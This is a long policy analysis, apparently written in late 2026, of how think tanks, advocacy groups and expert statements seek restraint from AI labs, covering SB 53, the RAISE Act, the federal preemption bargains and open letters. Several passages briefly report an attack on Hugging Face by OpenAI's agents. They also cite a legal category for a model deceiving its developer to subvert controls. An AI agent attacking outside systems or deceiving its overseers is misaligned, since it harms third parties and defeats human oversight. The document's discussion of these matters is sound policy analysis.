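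*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by GovAI's Markus Anderljung and more than 20 other people, proposed rules for the most capable models. Developers would assess a model's dangers, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide whether to release it, and monitor it afterward. The paper also discussed licensing. Some of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so people on both sides of a future negotiation had agreed on a text before officials asked for one.

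Two years later, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI included similar duties, and Anderljung had been a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted it. This makes GovAI's influence plausible. But the code had 13 chairs and vice-chairs and nearly 1,000 participants, and several labs had already adopted some of these practices, so no one can say which clauses depended on GovAI.

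The code also shows that writing a paper together commits the participants to little. The lab employees who worked on the 2023 paper could not promise that their companies would follow its advice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later signed the code, while Meta refused.

### Fellows in government offices

Think tanks also influence government through the people they train. Congressional offices have few staff members who understand AI. A fellowship can provide one at no cost to the office, because a donor pays the fellow's salary for a year or two. The fellow writes briefings, meets outside experts and helps draft bills. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a similar program for scientists in Congress since 1973.

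The Horizon Institute for Public Service places AI fellows in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy funds it, and Matheny was on its board when Cruz wrote his letter. In October 2023, Lazzaro (2023) highlighted a Politico investigation that found Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. RAND used some of its own Open Philanthropy money for a technology policy training program.

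Fellows raise suspicion because donors decide which subjects get extra staff. A senator who wants help with AI risk can have a fellow for free, but has to find the money for help with a subject that has no rich donor. Even an honest fellow may make an office more likely to hear from the organizations the fellow knows.

The Federalist (2024) made a much broader accusation. It described a draft bill that would have let officials order a general moratorium on the most advanced AI. It conceded that the bill was unlikely to pass, but claimed that organizations funded by Open Philanthropy were trying to impose it anyway through a "pipeline" into the Biden administration. Its example was Paul Christiano, the former head of the Alignment Research Center, who had joined the government's testing institute. Sharing a funder is not evidence that a group supports a moratorium, but the accusation shows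 how a placement program can make a moderate group seem closer to activists, as when The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* associated RAND with "doom" narratives.

The shared funding also makes it harder for officials to get an independent second opinion. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reports that another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, got its money from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. An official who gets the same advice from RAND, GovAI and this institute might think that three independent bodies had reached it. The advice may well be right, but the shared funding makes their agreement weaker evidence for it.

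Placing a fellow in an office is good evidence of access. Better evidence of influence would be a clause that a fellow drafted and the office would otherwise have left out. Offices rarely publish such drafts, so it is hard to credit Horizon's fellows with any particular case of restraint by a lab.

### The Foundation for American Innovation

The Foundation for American Innovation is closer to Republican officials. It began in 2014 as the Lincoln Network, which tried to connect Silicon Valley with conservative politics. Dean Ball drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan while working in the White House science office, and joined the Foundation as a senior fellow soon after the plan came out in July 2025.

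The plan called for CAISI to test advanced models for national security risks and for screening of people who order synthetic DNA. It would not have delayed any lab's model. Ball's career is weaker evidence of influence than Khan's, because Khan took his think tank's research into government, while Ball wrote the plan before he joined the Foundation. The Foundation gained someone who knows how this White House works, but that doesn't mean its research shaped the plan.

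Ball asks labs for less than Alstott did. In 2025 he proposed a private certification system much like the one in California's SB 813. He has also suggested trading federal transparency rules for limits on state AI laws. A lab could accept either proposal without giving anyone a veto over its releases.

Republican officials have sometimes considered stronger measures than these. In spring 2026, the White House discussed an order that would have required companies to get government testing and approval before releasing a model. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI laws, quotes White House adviser Kevin Hassett comparing the process to drug approval. The proposed authority was close to what Alstott had wanted in 2023. Free-market think tanks, advisers aligned with the industry and some academics opposed the order.

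Trump signed a milder order on June 2, the one behind the voluntary review framework. In *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the subcommittee chairman, describing the order, also mentioned a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Opponents of mandatory approval got most of what they wanted, but labs also had reason to lobby against it, so it is unclear whose objections mattered. Alstott's idea may have returned only because of new events. Encode reports that officials were meeting companies at the time about Anthropic's Mythos and other models that posed serious cybersecurity threats.

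A conservative think tank probably does get a better hearing from this administration, if only because its past work is less of a political liability. RAND had to answer for its work on Biden's order. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* describes a later inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum, which had supported the same order while receiving federal grants. But Khan worked on export controls under both Biden and Trump, which suggests that expertise can remain welcome after a change of party when the subject is competition with China. Asking a lab to hold back is more divisive, and no restraint can be traced to the better hearing the Foundation gets.

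### Standing with Clayton's task force

In October 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A think tank could qualify as a public interest group, but the force did not choose one for its first major study.

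At its first official meeting on October 15, the Super Intelligence Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the control of models. RAND has researchers on almost all of these. David Sacks co-chairs the council of advisers, and Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) counts one scientist among its first 13 appointees. The group campaigns against corporate influence in government, so it had reason to emphasize this, but business is clearly well represented on the council.

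Sacks is also one of two outside participants in the force, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The other is Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state who became head of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, in 2020. She probably got her place more because of her government career than because of Hoover's research on AI. None of the other people the newspaper names comes from RAND, CSET, GovAI or the Foundation for American Innovation, and there is no good evidence that any of these four organizations has influenced the force.

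RAND's position elsewhere in government seems secure. Matheny was still its president in May (RAND, 2026), two and a half years after the dispute over Biden's order. Its clients in the 2025 financial year included the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The research program that Matheny once ran belongs to the office Clayton now heads, which gives RAND a way to approach him. These are signs of credibility, but contracts for other research do not show that officials follow RAND's advice on AI.

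CSET and GovAI have fewer demonstrable results. Many of their former staff have held influential posts, but it is hard to find a 2026 decision that depended on either organization. The House subcommittee that discussed AI security in June heard from Google, the Frontier Model Forum (the labs' own industry association), a software security company and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. This is only one hearing, but it shows that officials can seriously discuss AI risk without these think tanks.

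The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, has tried to advise the force from outside. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes recommendations by the Council's Vinh Nguyen, the former National Security Agency official who also signed the evaluators' open letter. They cover industry self-regulation, the security of models that anyone can download, and talks with China. These recommendations will count as influence only if the force adopts something distinctive from them, since anyone can publish recommendations.

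### Proposals that nobody has to keep

RAND's best contribution to agreement between labs and officials may be a scale for computer security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024, defines five levels of protection for a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. The first level should stop amateurs, and the fifth the most capable governments. Google DeepMind has used these levels to set security recommendations in its own safety framework. A shared scale lets a lab and an official argue about whether a model needs level three or four, instead of what "secure" means. But RAND cannot make Google reach a level on schedule, or stop officials from demanding a higher one later.

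The Super Intelligence Force faces a similar problem. Its charter proposes examining whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. In a hypothetical case, officials want a report within one day and the labs offer ten. A think tank could study past incidents, find that investigators usually know the main facts by the third day and propose a three-day limit. Each side might accept this more readily than the other's offer, because neither would appear to have given in.

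The deal would still need promises that the think tank cannot make. Labs would want to know that prosecutors will not use an early, mistaken report against them, and only the government can promise that. Officials would want to know that labs will report embarrassing breaches as well as minor ones. A think tank has no inspectors, so it might never find out if a lab stayed silent. An evaluator with access to the lab's incident records could better verify compliance, and a legislature could set a penalty.

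Labs and officials can also negotiate without any of these organizations. In early December, company representatives met officials to discuss how to carry out the White House accord. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies committed to setting up internal teams and hiring outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want the independent committee that will oversee those teams to meet by January 31, 2027. The force's report to Trump is due about two weeks later. If it recommends RAND's security levels or another proposal that a think tank had already published in detail, that would be some of the first good evidence that a think tank influenced the report.

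## Groups that negotiate AI laws

Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Secure AI Project all seek restraint through legislation. Unlike a think tank's recommendations, a law applies to a lab whether or not the lab agrees. These groups can work without a lab's permission, but they need legislators who trust them and allies who will accept the compromises they make.

### Three groups and their demands

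Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, as a network of student volunteers. She told Qureshi (2026) that it later turned to uniting people who already had a stake in AI policy. Its allies include family-first conservatives, mothers who lost children to addictive AI companions, actors who fear voice cloning, and AI safety researchers. Encode campaigns for state laws on the most capable models and against federal attempts to override those laws.

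Encode says on its *Donate* page that it doesn't accept money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at the leading AI companies, although ordinary employees of all those companies have donated. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter asking labs to pause for six months, but Encode's bills would require much less than that.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, works mainly on federal policy. It wants binding federal rules and objects to letting labs decide for themselves whether a dangerous model is worth releasing. A government veto over releases would stop particular models but let development continue.

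Nick Beckstead co-founded and runs the Secure AI Project. The group endorsed Tom Steyer for governor of California, and a statement from his campaign lists the group's main demands as mandatory safety testing before release and mandatory minimum standards. Beckstead led the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX until the company collapsed in 2022, so critics could attack the group as they attacked METR. It is less clear who funds ARI and the Secure AI Project now.

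### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Encode co-sponsored the bill, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm backed it. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire annual auditors, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for a different approach.

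The March 2025 version of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May, before Wiener added safety duties based on the experts' report, so the Assembly's 45–7 vote in September is a better measure of support for those duties. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) records the Assembly vote and the bill's three sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

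The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model they release. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger.

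The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach". It also lists what legislators gave up to reduce opposition after adding the safety duties:

- They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full duties.
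- They let labs send the state confidential summaries of the risks of models used only internally, instead of publishing the assessments.
- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Anthropic was the only lab to support the bill publicly. Project Liberty (2025) reports that Wiener asked Google, Meta and OpenAI for their views in writing that July, and that most companies stayed neutral. More of the opposition came from trade groups. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it.

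OpenAI also tried to change the bill. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that OpenAI urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European code of practice. OpenAI had already done both. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argued that the change could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements. Newsom signed the bill without the change at the end of September.

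### What the laws have produced

SB 53 requires disclosure, the mildest grade of restraint. TensorFeed, a small news site, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have published frameworks for complying with the law. Revanur concedes that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. She thinks the greater benefit is that states are building the capacity to regulate AI and could act quickly if Congress does not.

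The law also lets the state enforce a lab's plan. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own plan required. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only for models that could work autonomously for long periods, and that this model could not. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI had no definitive test of that ability and relied on proxies and expert judgment. Calvin disagreed with OpenAI's reading and complained that the company would neither admit departing from the plan nor update it.

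Before SB 53, a lab that ignored its safety plan risked mostly embarrassment, so this dispute could not have taken the same form. But the law lets each lab write its own plan and remove commitments it dislikes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Enforcement may therefore encourage labs to promise less.

An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents later exposed another gap. The attack is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 would probably depend on the law's category for deception. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behavior. Lawyers could argue about every part of that definition. The public may not learn how the state interprets it, because incident reports are confidential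 and the first anonymized summary is not due until January 2027. California has sued OpenAI over the attack, but not necessarily because of SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provision in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That December, Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the entire text with language from SB 53. The amended act no longer has the ban, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office. It takes effect in January 2027.

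The original RAISE Act could have delayed a model's release. The amended version, like SB 53, mainly requires disclosure, though a lab that has to describe its safeguards may also fix some of them. Neither law can halt training. Revanur argues that each law makes the next one easier to pass, and points out that Illinois has since passed the audit requirement that California dropped.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

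In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which then had three full-time employees. The subpoenas were part of its court battle with Elon Musk over OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief in the case that supported some of Musk's arguments.

OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether Musk was involved. Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #15* that OpenAI also asked about contacts with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI. Calvin's subpoena also demanded his private communications about SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode's brief and the fact that it had not fully disclosed its funding raised legitimate questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's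 competitors. He noted subpoenas are a normal part of litigation.

Calvin replied that Musk neither funded Encode nor was involved in SB 53, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Encode refused to hand over documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, received a similar demand. He said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports that OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, and failed to find the links to Musk it was looking for.

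Kwon's explanation covers part of what OpenAI requested, since a company may reasonably ask who is paying for a brief filed against it. It is much harder to see why a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure required one lawyer's private messages about a California safety bill, unless OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind the bill too. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great."

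Encode kept its standing with legislators after the subpoenas. The Assembly passed the bill about a month later, and *What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office in July 2026, quotes Calvin among those praising a federal bill that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-wrote. A sponsor has to win votes to pass a bill, and a hostile lab must still obey the law if it passes.

Hostility still limits what a group can do. OpenAI is unlikely to show Encode an unreleased model or confidentially discuss a voluntary delay with it. Encode seems to have wanted to preserve some relationship with OpenAI, since Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to describe the subpoena publicly, and he praised OpenAI's safety research when he did. Revanur had to weigh how hard to push back against a company she would be negotiating with for years.

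Close ties to a lab can also hurt a group. David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and took Wiener's defense of the company as proof that the two were working together. A group that only Anthropic likes could have more trouble with this White House than one that OpenAI has subpoenaed. Encode has kept some distance from Anthropic too, as Calvin's criticism of the company's draft federal bill shows.

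### The bargain of October 2025

State laws gave these groups something to trade. Companies dislike following different rules in different states, and many want Congress to override ("preempt") state AI laws with federal law. In October 2025, Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House, and Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed that safety advocates accept some preemption in return for federal rules on the most capable models. Second Thoughts' *A Coalition For The Future* reports that this "grand bargain" dominated many private conversations at The Curve, an AI conference that month.

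Ball's version, set out in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would require labs that spend heavily on research to disclose how they evaluate and reduce severe risks, and developers of widely used models to publish how they want those models to behave. For three years, states could not pass AI laws aimed at developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws on fraud, privacy and civil rights would still apply to AI, and the federal disclosure duties would continue after the three years.

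Safety advocates had just won disclosure in California, so Ball was offering them little beyond a national version of it. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, thought they would need more, such as light testing before release, to risk their alliances. But he agreed that they should make a deal soon, because he expected their position to weaken.

Leicht reasoned that voters would care more about AI as it entered their lives, but mainly about jobs and child safety. Unions and parents' groups had willingly helped defeat a ban on state AI laws because it threatened every group's preferred policy. They had much less reason to fight for a clause on catastrophic risk, and might give it up to pass their own bill. A well-funded industry campaign could also scare legislators away from safety groups, which have no large bloc of voters. Waiting for the 2026 midterm elections would make AI more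 partisan, and even sympathetic Democrats would struggle to get a partisan bill through the Senate.

A week later, Leicht added that the technology-friendly officials around Sacks at least understood AI. He warned that if safety advocates helped push them out, populists who understood it less would probably replace them.

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, called the plan "a terrible idea". He thought Leicht overestimated the industry's money and that preemption lacked the votes to pass. Its supporters had been unable to find 50 votes in the Senate and would probably need 60 next time. Democrats would demand exceptions for causes such as child safety, and each exception would lose Republican votes. He also thought that abandoning the coalition would confirm critics' view of safety advocates as schemers colluding with the industry, and would leave the advocates without allies in later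 fights. Hashim preferred a narrower trade, in which Congress would regulate catastrophic risk and preempt state laws only on that subject.

Leicht and Hashim agreed that safety groups were likely to need help in future. Leicht doubted that allies would provide it, while Hashim thought they certainly wouldn't after a betrayal.

### Who could have signed

Leicht's plan for the negotiations shows how little the safety groups could promise. He wanted talks to begin in private, led by organizations with fewer ties to the coalition. Groups with closer ties would never endorse the deal. They would express "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they were not fighting it.

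Encode could have kept a promise to stay quiet, but it could not have stopped allies such as a union or a parents' group, which had more voters behind them, from fighting the deal. An ally who discovered the private message would have had good reason to campaign harder. On the other side, Ball no longer worked for the White House and likewise could not promise that it, the labs or the trade associations would accept his terms.

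Events in 2026 partly tested this. On June 4, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft bill with much stronger duties than Ball's. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large labs would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and could have been fined up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, the bill would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models.

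The coalition did not accept the trade. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the preemption clause drew immediate scrutiny from consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Some safety advocates objected too. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for the most capable models, but judged it harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption.

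Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the preemption and introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Calvin called it "very much a step in the right direction", and Leicht thought it was worth pursuing. ARI wanted further changes. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that state laws would lose force immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up. ARI also complained that the preemption had no end date and that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

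In November, Trahan released an outline that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, an approach known as floor preemption. The outline addresses much of ARI's complaint about preemption, but the Democrats' winning control of Congress two weeks earlier probably did more to change her position than any one group's statement. The table compares the offers.

| Proposal | Main duties for labs | What states would lose |
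|---|---|---|
| Ball, October 2025 | Disclose safety practices and intended model behavior | Four kinds of AI law, for three years |
| Leicht, October 2025 | Disclosure plus light testing or basic company-wide rules | Rules on the most capable models and some other AI laws |
| Hashim, October 2025 | Disclosure and perhaps testing | Rules on the most capable models only |
| Draft bill, June 2026 | Safety plans and audits every six months | Laws on how companies build models, for three years |
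| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | New duties for developers in those areas, with no end date |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | The same, plus audits of AI that helps build AI | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

Each group could offer or withhold its own endorsement, and legislators changed the bill partly to win endorsements. This gave the groups useful bargaining power, which they could use without speaking for their allies.

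### Preemption by December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on those rules from a budget bill. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* found that left-wing Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and far-right populists had all opposed the moratorium. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that a second attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill also failed.

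In December 2025 President Trump tried to act without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered onerous. By May 2026 other agencies had stalled on much of the order, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The pressure may still have had some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's xAI.

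These events support Hashim's forecast that a broad deal could not pass. They also suggest he was right about the narrower trade, which won over groups that had rejected the June draft. Even some Republicans who defend state power might accept it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

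Leicht was right that AI would become a major election issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But Leicht had doubted that alarming incidents would do much for rules on catastrophic risk. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by July the bill on offer included independent audits and a way for the government to halt a release. Safety groups that waited were offered better terms than Ball's, and SB 53 stayed in force while they waited.

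These groups still have no federal law, so Leicht's warning about partisan bills could still prove right. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they will need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by December 1, and she may go ahead without him. If she does, the version that best protects state laws will lose its Republican co-author, which would broadly fit Hashim's prediction that concessions to Democrats would lose Republican support.

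## Conveners and signatories of expert statements

In July 2026, OpenAI endorsed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development. Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed less than a year earlier, helped organize the statement. Notebookcheck names Guidelight AI Standards as the other organizer. Opponents like these can support the same statement because they only have to agree on a few sentences.

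Signing a statement shows that someone is willing to express a view in public. To negotiate, a person or organization also needs a mandate, which is authorization from some group to offer or accept terms. They must then persuade the people with power over a lab's decisions, such as whether to delay a model. Most of the eminent people who have signed warnings about AI have neither a mandate nor power over those decisions.

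### Five texts from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. It also called for outside audits, new regulators and legal liability for harm. The pause had to be verifiable, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how to verify it.

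More than 31,000 people signed the open letter, including Yoshua Bengio, the founder of an AI research institute in Quebec, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. No leader of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed it. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed the call. Elon Musk signed the letter and publicly launched his own lab, xAI, within four months.

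Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, signed it.

Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement had even less nuance, so a lack of detail cannot have been his only objection. Meyer suspects that lab leaders liked the new statement because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, explained that in a longer text "people might object to small details".

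These two texts make a good comparison because little else changed in the two months between them, although they had different conveners. The pause also threatened OpenAI more than its competitors, which could have spent the six months catching up with GPT-4.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. No head of a leading lab signed, though SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reports that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic did.

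*Pacing the Frontier* came out nine months later, soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask any lab to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

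The last text is a research paper that the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on September 28, 2026. Its more than 20 authors include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They warn of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but a lab could run enough copies of an expert-level system to add the equivalent of millions more, and those copies could then build better successors.

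Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the authors consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, because shortages of computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. They still want governments to prepare, and their suggestions include embedded auditors, a limit on how fast AI capabilities grow, and the option to shut down dangerous experiments.

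| Text | Demand | Convener | Lab leaders who signed | What they did afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Halt the largest training runs for six months | FLI | None from the three leading labs; Musk signed | Musk launched xAI |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Center for AI Safety | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Altman's company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 |
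| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | FLI | None | Not applicable; the labs carried on |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Prepare tools for a possible slowdown | Encode and Guidelight AI Standards | Amodei and several chief scientists | Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators |
| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | Monitor automated research and prepare ways to constrain it | Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy | Pachocki and Clark, in a personal capacity | OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors |

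The last column shows only the order of events. OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators before the September paper recommended them, and labs signed the White House accord only a day after the paper came out.

### Why lab leaders support a later slowdown

Lab leaders have been most willing to support texts that required no immediate sacrifice. The pause letter quoted OpenAI's earlier view that at some point the most advanced labs might need to limit how fast they increased computing power, and added, "That point is now." OpenAI's leaders did not sign. In its 2026 endorsement, OpenAI again said that the world would need to slow AI's progress "at some point in the future", having accepted the principle for more than three years without naming a date.

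This position could be sincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a game where each does best by acting selfishly, although all would gain from cooperating. As an invented example, suppose two labs each expect to lose 6 units from accidents and misuse if both race. If both slow down, each loses 3, mostly in delayed revenue. If only one slows down, it loses 10 as its customers leave, and the other loses 2. Whatever one lab does, the other loses less by racing, so both race and lose 6. A lab leader could therefore want a joint slowdown, ask the government to help enforce one, and keep racing until it does.

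A leader who never intends to slow down could sign the same request, because the tools may never exist, so signing isn't evidence that a leader would slow down. Accepting a burden before others have to is better evidence, and Amodei did this in September when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

The September paper fits the pattern less well. A speed limit on AI capabilities would be expensive for a lab, yet Pachocki and Clark signed a paper that suggests one. However, the paper offers it as one example among many, and both men wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. Events such as the attack on Hugging Face, which the paper cites, had also changed what insiders were willing to say, and some authors might have refused to sign a year earlier.

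Conveners who want lab leaders to sign a statement have to accept less clear wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, accused *Pacing the Frontier* of "softpedaling". He objected that it opened with AI's benefits and relied on phrases such as "emerging risks", which could mean a stolen password or human extinction. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but defends it, arguing that a more explicit text would have attracted fewer important signatories.

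Mowshowitz is probably right about the signatures. But the ambiguity also makes the request easy to satisfy without restraining anyone. The government could fund a few years of research into monitoring data centers and say it was supporting the effort, even if nobody ever agreed to use the results.

### Who the signatories can speak for

The more than 1,200 lab employees on the list disagree about what they want, so they can't negotiate as a bloc. One OpenAI employee, who signs as viemccoy, promised to fight any permanent pause. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, so neither could accept a one-year delay on the other's behalf.

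akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserves the list from the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. By a count that Mowshowitz relays, those who had signed by that evening made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough, but the signatories were clearly a minority at every lab.

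Some conveners and signatories know officials well. Dean Ball, who drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan, had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, was a consultant to Anthropic. They could tell a lab what the government might accept, but officials would reasonably treat them as the lab's representatives.

Signing gives an employee no protection or power at work. Jasmine Wang signed *Pacing the Frontier* while at OpenAI, and about two months later the company dismissed her, Balesni and Korbak. There is no evidence that her signature was a reason, and OpenAI had endorsed the statement. Still, it is hard to negotiate with a side that can dismiss you.

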